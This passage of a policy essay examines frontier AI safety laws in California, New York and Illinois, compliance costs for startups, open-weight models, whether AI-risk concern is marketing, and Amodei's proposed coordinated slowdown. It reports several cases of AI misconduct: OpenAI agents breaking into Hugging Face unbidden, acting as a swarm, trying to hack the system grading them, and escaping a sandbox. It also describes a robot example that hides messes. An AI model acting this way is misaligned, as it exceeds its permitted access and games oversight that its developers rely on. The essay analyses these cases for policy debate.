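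The Illinois audit is harder to do cheaply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Few people have that expertise, so auditors may be able to charge a lot. If the work depends on how many models a developer has rather than its sales, a company with $500 million in revenue could pay nearly as much as Anthropic. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator who sponsored the bill, told reporters that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. If he is right, competition between them should keep the price down.

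Even free-market analysts disagree about laws like these. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Companies near the line

For a startup well below the thresholds, the three state laws fit Amodei's claim that Anthropic favors rules that help smaller developers. It is less clear that the laws will help a startup as it grows.

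A fixed cost that begins at a revenue threshold gives a company a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns, and crossing a $500 million threshold costs it $5 million a year. It would need another $25 million in revenue to recover that cost, so it would make less profit with revenue between $500 million and $525 million than it would just below the threshold.

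This distortion is real but minor in an industry that grows so fast. A company growing by 20% a year would pass through the gap in about three months. Anthropic's revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and at that pace the gap lasts about a week. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so if a company crosses the threshold in March, the heavier duties don't apply until January. A startup that sells a controlling stake to a large company loses the exemption much sooner, because its new owner's revenue counts too, but that owner can afford the lawyers.

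### Thresholds that age

A threshold that exempts small companies today may not exempt them later, even if the law stays the same. With inflation of 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money. The computing threshold could become outdated faster. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost about $17 million in five years, and many more companies will be able to afford one.

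Using two thresholds together reduces the problem. A small company that passes the computing threshold still has only the light duties until its revenue passes $500 million. MultiState recounts in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that the act originally had a different second test, a training cost above $100 million. A cost test also exempts companies that find cheaper ways to train, but the exemption would have covered very rich companies too.

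SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must take advice from the open-source community, among others, and try to let developers know in advance whether the law will cover them. But only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, which would have been quicker, but legislators removed that power. Accelerationists have some reason to welcome the removal, because an official who can raise a threshold without a vote can usually lower it too. SB 53 also says, which they have less reason to like, that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The exemption therefore depends on later legislatures, as Amodei's critics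 suspect.

### When customers ignore the exemption

Even if a law exempts a small developer, its customers can still demand that it comply. A bank used to seeing Anthropic's audit report may ask a startup for one too. Airia (2026) predicts that duties under SB 315 will spread to other companies through contracts and procurement. Airia sells compliance tools, so it would profit if companies believed this, but the prediction is plausible. Europe's experience with the GDPR, the data protection law that Vance criticized in Paris, gives some evidence about how customers behave.

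The most useful study is *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg. The EU began to enforce the GDPR on May 25, 2018. The researchers tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising, audience measurement and content hosting. A week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors a website used for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%, from about 14 to about 12. Advertising vendors lost the most. Companies that sold help with privacy compliance were the exception, and gained customers.

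Websites were more likely to keep their largest vendors, so those vendors had a larger share of a smaller market. Johnson and his co-authors measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares. The score is 0.25 if four vendors have a quarter of the market each, and 0.33 if one has half and the other three have a sixth each. In the study, the score rose by 17%, mostly because vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share among the vendors that handle personal data.

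This supports Vance's complaint that regulation burdens small firms, but the effect didn't last in every category. By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, so figures from the first week alone would greatly overstate the lasting damage. The changes persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

In slides about the study, Johnson and colleagues (2020) suggest that a privacy law might hurt competition because large vendors have more resources for compliance and because websites may prefer large vendors for their better products. Threshold exemptions address only the first problem. A separate study of more than 110,000 websites, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, found that even sites aimed at people outside the EU, which the GDPR did not bind, cut their connections to technology vendors. Rules can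 evidently change what companies buy even where they have no legal force. Most vendors lost market share, while Google gained.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI safety laws would have the same effect. The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, while the three state laws spare small developers most of the compliance costs. The GDPR also made websites answerable for how they handled their visitors' data, which gave them a direct reason to drop any vendor they didn't trust. A bank, by contrast, doesn't break any of the state laws by using a model from a small developer that has no safety framework. The GDPR affected a market with many vendors, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. Given the lower costs for small developers, the preference for large vendors with better products is the more likely of Johnson's two explanations to carry over to AI.

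Disclosure laws may also make it easier for a startup to satisfy customers who ask about safety. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks, so a startup can copy the best of them for free instead of inventing its own method, though it still has to do the testing it promises.

### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. People can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, and the developer may never find out. Any rule that depends on the developer keeping control of the model therefore burdens open-weight developers more, whatever their revenue.

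The state laws mostly avoid this problem. The framework has to cover the security of *unreleased* weights, so a developer can still publish them. An open-weight developer has to report critical incidents, but California's reporting deadline runs only from when the developer discovers one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also accepted that when an outsider has modified a model, the developer's report may explain the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

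A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would be very different. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that in July 2026 members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. Hochul has said that New York could require a "kill switch" too, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer that has released its model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. Unless legislators made an exception, such a rule would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models.

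Stricter rules for open-weight models would protect the companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic. They might still be justified. A developer can't recall a dangerous model once its weights are released, so a rule that treated open and closed models alike would ignore a real difference in risk. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models "while also addressing the specific risks that they bring". Whether that is possible depends on what the rules require. A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights, but it can't promise to control the model afterwards.

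Some open-weight developers are large. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, has been among the best-known defenders of open weights. A ban on open weights could hurt Meta, help other large companies and take a free product away from thousands of startups.

### Approval and the price of waiting

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing before release would make delay, rather than paperwork, the main burden on developers, and delay hurts small companies more. A large developer can keep selling its current model while it waits for permission to release the next one. A startup with its first frontier model has nothing else to sell. If it spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, a 20-week delay costs it about $46 million. The delay also protects the established companies' models from a new competitor.

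A revenue exemption would spare the startup, but Amodei's essay sets its threshold in computing power. He could reasonably reply that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company trains it. His two aims, to catch dangerous models and to favor small competitors, conflict most directly here. The three state laws avoid the conflict because they let anyone release a model without permission.

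New York's experience so far gives some support to Sacks's fear of long queues. Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, and the oversight office had opened registration by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A small staff does little harm to developers when the office only receives reports. If the same office had to approve each model, a startup could run out of money while it waited. Legislators could set a deadline after which an untested model may go on sale, but then a slow office would let through models it was supposed to stop.

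### Does safety policy centralize power?

Beyond the cost of compliance, some accelerationists, including Sacks, object that safety policy centralizes power. Matthew Petti made a similar case in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026. He argues that would-be regulators, including leaders of the AI industry, want to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He says a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public unable to understand the state of AI or defend itself against harmful uses.

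As evidence of what safety advocates want, Petti cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by prominent people in the field. In the hopeful one, the US government forces the AI companies to merge under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Readers may reasonably find this alarming, but it isn't proposed legislation, and Petti's description fits the actual laws badly. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't restrict who may do research, and they require the largest companies to publish more about their models than they otherwise might. Those companies may redact trade secrets, but without the laws the public would have no right to see any of this information. Petti's charge would apply better to a licensing system, or to an antitrust waiver that let the leading developers slow down together.

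Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for spreading AI widely in an August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. "People and institutions with competing interests naturally check and balance each other," he wrote, concluding that the best path is to deliver superintelligence to everyone. Casey Newton, a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied in Platformer that Zuckerberg's proposals match Meta's commercial interests. He also argued that Zuckerberg has no answer to a harm that people can't learn from and correct in time, such as an engineered pandemic.

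Newton's second point is more important. Competing powers check each other when each can defend itself against the rest. If attack is much easier than defense, giving everyone the same weapon makes everyone less safe. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that AI does what its owner wants. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although no one at OpenAI chose to attack it, and having more owners would not have prevented that. But Hugging Face would have been easier to protect if its defenders had AI as capable as the models that broke in. For cybersecurity, at least, there is a strong case for getting powerful models to many people quickly.

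Amodei replies to the charge of centralization that computing costs concentrate economic power anyway. He adds that this is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will survive. The relative costs support his reply in the case of disclosure laws. Even a $5 million compliance bill would add only 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run. An investor willing to pay for the smaller run would probably not refuse because of the added 5%.

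The reply is weaker for stricter rules. If computing costs have already left only a few competitors, losing one more matters a great deal. Open weights are also the main way around those costs, since a company that can't afford to train a frontier model can download one and adapt it. Running the model still costs money, but usually much less than training it. A rule that kept the best models closed would therefore worsen the concentration that Amodei describes.

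California has tried to address the cost of computing directly. SB 53 provides for a group of 14 experts and representatives to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people the resources to do AI research. If computing costs are the main barrier, such a cluster could help small developers more than repealing every disclosure rule would. But the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and a public cluster would have to be enormous to train a model that could compete with Anthropic's.

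## Did concern about AI risk come before the commercial interest in it?

The drawbacks of a safety rule matter less to someone who thinks the danger behind it is a sales pitch. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown while OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and skeptics noticed the timing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorts their suspicions into three stories. In the first, companies call their products dangerous to advertise them, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In the second, talk of extinction draws press attention away from plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which the public comes to trust only a few large companies with AI and the law shuts out the rest.

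Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders worried before they had companies, and that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". The second claim is the easiest to check because it depends on dates.

### Warnings before there was an industry

In a 1951 talk in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon surpass us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast the same year, he considered turning off the machines' power at strategic moments, but thought people would still feel greatly humbled. The electronics firm Ferranti delivered one of the first commercial computers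 to Turing's university that year, but its customers wanted computers for arithmetic, and warnings about a threat to humanity would not have helped sell them.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the problem more exactly in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine can escape its designer's limits, citing a checkers program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He also warned that a fast machine may do its damage before a human can react. If we cannot interfere once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem. The boat in Clark's talk, which chased points and never finished its race, is a small example.

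Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, reasoned that a machine smarter than any person could design a still smarter one, and so on. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so accelerationists can also claim him as a forerunner.

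Eliezer Yudkowsky started out closer to the accelerationists. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI quickly. He then decided that an AI with the wrong goals would be fatal and turned the institute toward preventing that. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the threats to human existence, and in 2003 he imagined an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because it was told to make them. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could kill people without hating them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

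None of these writers had an AI product to sell, though Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations, which gave it some reason to sound urgent. The dates refute the claim that AI companies invented the fear, but they don't show that the fear is justified, because many false beliefs have lasted much longer.

### Amodei before Anthropic

Alexander's main example of a company leader is Dario Amodei. On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Yudkowsky and three others to debate MIRI's strategy. The record of their conversation is 62 pages long. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later.

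In 2016 Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper concerns accidents, meaning harm that a designer did not intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none. The paper sets aside more extreme scenarios as unnecessary to its argument. Amodei was working at Google by then, so the paper doesn't come from outside the industry. But a company trying to awe its customers with a terrifying product would be unlikely to choose a cleaning robot that covers up messes as its example.

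Alexander also quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he worked mainly on safety and hoped that rival organizations could be made to cooperate as AI grew more powerful. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander cites, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, that year to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley said that Greg Brockman kept bringing the discussion back to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Amodei was proposing a coordinated slowdown, and Brockman was among the biggest donors to Leading the Future.

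Sam Altman's record of concern about AI risk is shorter. In February 2015, while he ran Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI launched ten months later, so a cynic could say he wrote the post to prepare for the launch.

Someone who was sincere in 2013 can still exploit the fear today, and skeptics can cite a 2019 episode at OpenAI. That February, the company announced its language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The announcement made headlines around the world. A month later OpenAI created a for-profit arm to attract investors, and in November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode shows that a warning can bring publicity whether or not anyone intends it to, but it doesn't show that the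 fear was fake.

### The worriers who built the companies

The history also helps the skeptics because many of the people who warned about AI went on to found or fund the companies that build it. Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders had met him through the institute's annual conference. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start two organizations that study threats to human survival, and he led Anthropic's first large round of investment. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. That year a commenter on a forum post by Akash, *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, said that the AI safety community had created the race to build human-level AI.

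Holden Karnofsky, another participant in the 2013 debate, has even closer ties to AI companies. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

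Such closeness can suppress criticism. The forum essay *What just happened?* faults the safety community for being unwilling to challenge power, and its main example is that members rarely criticized AI companies until recently. This is a real problem, and it affects how far to trust an evaluator drawn from the same circle.

The overlap between people who fear AI and people who invest in it suggests that marketing does not explain the fear. A person who expects AI to become enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to invest in it, so fear and investment will go together even if neither causes the other. That expectation came decades before the AI companies and led people to found some of them. This is awkward for safety advocates, because their warnings may have sped up the development they feared.

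### What researchers outside the companies think

If fear of AI were a sales pitch, most researchers with nothing to sell would not share it. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research group that began as a MIRI project, conducted the survey in 2024. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

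The group has asked such questions since 2016, and its methods change little from one survey to the next. The 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows how far the results can be trusted. AI Impacts reports that the researchers wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents could earn about $50.

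*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who were asked "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" extinction or similar disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A different group, chosen at random, was asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The higher median is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the wording. Alexander's "over half" may therefore partly reflect the wording, and none of these figures is a measurement of the danger.

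A 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias if worried people are more likely to answer. Suppose that everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%. Then the share of all the researchers contacted who would give at least 10% is still

0.15 × 37.8% ≈ 6%

on the least alarming wording and about 8% on the most alarming. That would be far below half, though still more than a thousand researchers.

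The bias is probably much smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit when asked about extinction. Only 10.3% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median answer was also 5%. By contrast, among people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard because the topic interested them, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

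According to the FAQ, researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023. Between those years, OpenAI released ChatGPT, investors put much more money into AI, and company executives began talking to parliaments about extinction. If corporate publicity had caused researchers' fear, the median should have risen. It seems to have risen in 2024, because a majority put the probability at 10% or higher, which means the median was at least 10%. But AI had also become much more capable by then.

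Earlier polls had found similar worries. The forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* mentions one from a conference on global catastrophic risks around 2008. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) gives the result of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which took place before ChatGPT's release.

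| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk conference, 2008 | People attending | Median of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | About one chance in three that superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
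| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 37.8% to 51.4% gave at least 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 researchers | More than half gave at least 10% |

The questions differ too much to show a trend, and the people at the 2008 conference had chosen to focus on catastrophes. But the table is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of AI began as marketing.

Critics object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that the survey focuses on extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask about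 it. A University College London team questioned more than 4,000 researchers and reached a different conclusion, reported in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of those invited answered what seems to be the same survey. Both results can also be right, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

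Alexander overstates his case when he writes that outsiders are *just as* concerned. Insiders who speak in public tend to give much higher risk estimates than the median researcher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These insiders may know more, or the most frightened people may be the ones who speak up. But to refute the claim that the concern is a plot, Alexander only needs to show that many worried people gain nothing from it, and he does. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported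 a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Quitting, and attacking Anthropic

Giving up money for a belief is better evidence of sincerity than answering a survey. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI. Alexander presents Hinton and Bengio as experts unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton became unaffiliated only when he resigned, after ten years at Google. He was also 75, so he gave up less future income than a younger man would have. LeCun says he isn't worried, but he runs a $3 billion AI company and so has a commercial interest of his own.

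Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although by Alexander's account refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on these agreements, and he kept his shares, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused.

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. If the fear were marketing, they would express more of it in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but he had worked at both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher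 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's exit was "orchestrated". The timing makes this look somewhat plausible, because within days Amodei said that he mostly agreed with Coxon and published his plan for a slowdown, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. But Coxon had accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and a senior colleague had admitted that the company lacked a plan for its central problem. Few companies would stage that shortly before a share offering. Amodei had been thinking about cooperation between laboratories since 2017, and he may simply have seen that people were finally listening. The timing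 fits either account, but messages or drafts exchanged before the resignation would prove Sacks right.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In 2023, the same nonprofit had persuaded Altman and Amodei to sign a one-sentence warning about extinction. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

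This counts against the view that safety groups work for Anthropic, since groups that did would not try to spoil its share offering. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had already attacked people at AI companies in September. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argued that utilitarians at these companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Motives are also mixed here, because Hendrycks has advised Musk's company xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and some of the signers were accelerationists who oppose Anthropic for their own reasons. Because accelerationists signed, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people fear AI, but their signing doesn't make the organizers Anthropic's allies.

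### Would the plot pay?

Alexander's remaining argument is that a corporate plot would be foolish. This is less obvious than he suggests. Suppose that frightening talk raises a company's value by a fraction *g*, but also raises by *q* the probability of harsh rules that would destroy a fraction *l* of that value. The talk pays when

*g* > *q* × *l*.

If talking about AI risk adds 5% to a company's value and harsh rules would halve that value, the talk is profitable as long as it makes those rules less than 10 percentage points more likely. An executive who expected Washington to block strict regulation might well decide the talk was worthwhile.

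However, a company can usually get the same benefit without talking about extinction. It can show that its model is powerful by publishing the model's results in mathematics or medicine. Talk of extinction also makes enemies and could lead to a pause in AI development, which would hurt Anthropic far more than a good slogan could help it. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

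Each version of the plot also has its own problem. Advertising doesn't easily explain why Amodei went on to ask for a law that could block his own products. If the aim was to distract people from ordinary harms, it failed, since voters were rejecting data centers across the country by November. If the aim was to shut out startups, it made little sense for Anthropic to back state laws that exempt them. The capture explanation could become more plausible if mandatory testing before release became law, and it could be true even if nobody is lying.

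Timing is the skeptics' best remaining evidence. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings came when the companies had upcoming share offerings and their products were taking off, though he grants that the concern is old and motivated many of the founders. The warnings also coincided with a launch. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, covered the executives' calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in the same issue of their newsletter. But AI companies now release models so often that almost any warning will fall near a launch. New models are also what alarm people, so sincere warnings would come around launches too. To distinguish real fear from marketing, one would have to compare launches that revealed a new danger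 with launches that did not, since marketing would produce warnings at both.

### Sincere but mistaken

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, rejects the claim that warnings about AI risk are marketing, but he still distrusts the people giving them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that the insiders believe what they say and that hype is only a by-product. But he regards them as ideologues. He says that nearly all of them belong to the Rationalist community, which formed online around techniques for clear thinking, and that its members have persuaded one another of extreme conclusions. He also doubts that Coxon gave up much, and expects him to find another well-paid job in AI safety almost at once.

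The job prospects matter little, because even a good salary may not replace shares worth millions. The point about shared beliefs is much stronger, and statistics can make it precise. If *n* people's errors are correlated with one another to a degree *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. A hundred Rationalists who read the same essays and go to the same parties may therefore provide little more evidence than a pair of strangers would.

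Karpf's argument is stronger against the high estimates than against concern about AI risk in general. The survey respondents who had hardly thought about the subject belong to no such community, and half of them still gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. Turing and Wiener reached their conclusions before the Rationalists were born. It would be reasonable to trust the outsiders' number more than Irving's 50%, but a 5% chance of extinction would still justify a good deal of caution.

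Christiano has worked for OpenAI, a nonprofit and the government, which shows how hard it is to classify these people by affiliation. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. A skeptic can call him an insider, an outsider or an ideologue and be partly right each time, but none of these labels helps explain why OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. People can investigate that without trusting Christiano.

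## Is a coordinated slowdown a cartel?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By the next day, critics were calling the plan a cartel. A person can accept every warning about AI and still object to this remedy, because he asks rival companies to agree on how fast they will compete.

### What Amodei proposed

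Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, he was alarmed by how the OpenAI agents behaved when they attacked Hugging Face. They worked as a swarm, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

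He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can teach them a great deal, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models under his plan, which he calls pacing, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

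- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Coordination among democracies:** frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some useful forms of this are "legally challenging" and need government support.
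- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

He wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). According to Reason, the plan for China is for the United States to ban sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Both countries would test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Amodei concedes that either side could hide a model from such a body.

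Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting. Their support is hard to interpret, because a slowdown would appeal both to people who were frightened of AI and to people who were tired of paying for a race.

### Sacks's answer

Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead with a slowdown. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But Constantin reports that he also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He rejected an approval regime too, arguing that product liability and the market already discipline AI companies.

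Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took up the theme on September 15. He doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the request as digging a moat. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a *broad* exemption, although Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one. The written requests would show whether the companies asked for more in private than Amodei did in public. If they did, that would be good evidence for Sacks's view.

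Sacks is right that a company can be careful without a waiver, because antitrust law leaves each company free to slow down by itself. In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents escaped a sandbox again, Fortune reported. But Sacks's phrase "agree not to build" is a slip, because antitrust law polices exactly that kind of agreement between rival companies.

The harder problem is that a company may have little reason to slow down alone for a year. Suppose that by doing so it loses $10 billion in sales to its rivals and cuts the chance of a $300 billion accident by 5 percentage points. Expected damage falls by $15 billion, but a company that would have to pay a tenth of the damage saves only $1.5 billion, so it keeps racing, and its rivals reason the same way. If four such companies slow down together, none loses sales to the others, and expected damage falls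 by $60 billion.

Companies that fix prices are in a similar position, since each would like the others to keep prices high while it undercuts them. The need for an agreement is therefore no evidence of whether its members want safety or profit.

### What buyers lose, and who keeps the lead

Rivals who agree to sell less can charge more. Some buyers pay the higher price, and others go without something they would have bought at the competitive price. An agreement to limit quality has a similar effect. Suppose competition would double a chatbot's usefulness in a year, but a slowdown stretches the doubling to two years. After one year the chatbot is about 1.41 times as useful as before, instead of twice as useful. A customer who pays the same monthly fee is paying about 41% more for each unit of usefulness than under competition. In the example of the four companies, the slowdown serves the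 public only if buyers lose less than $60 billion by waiting.

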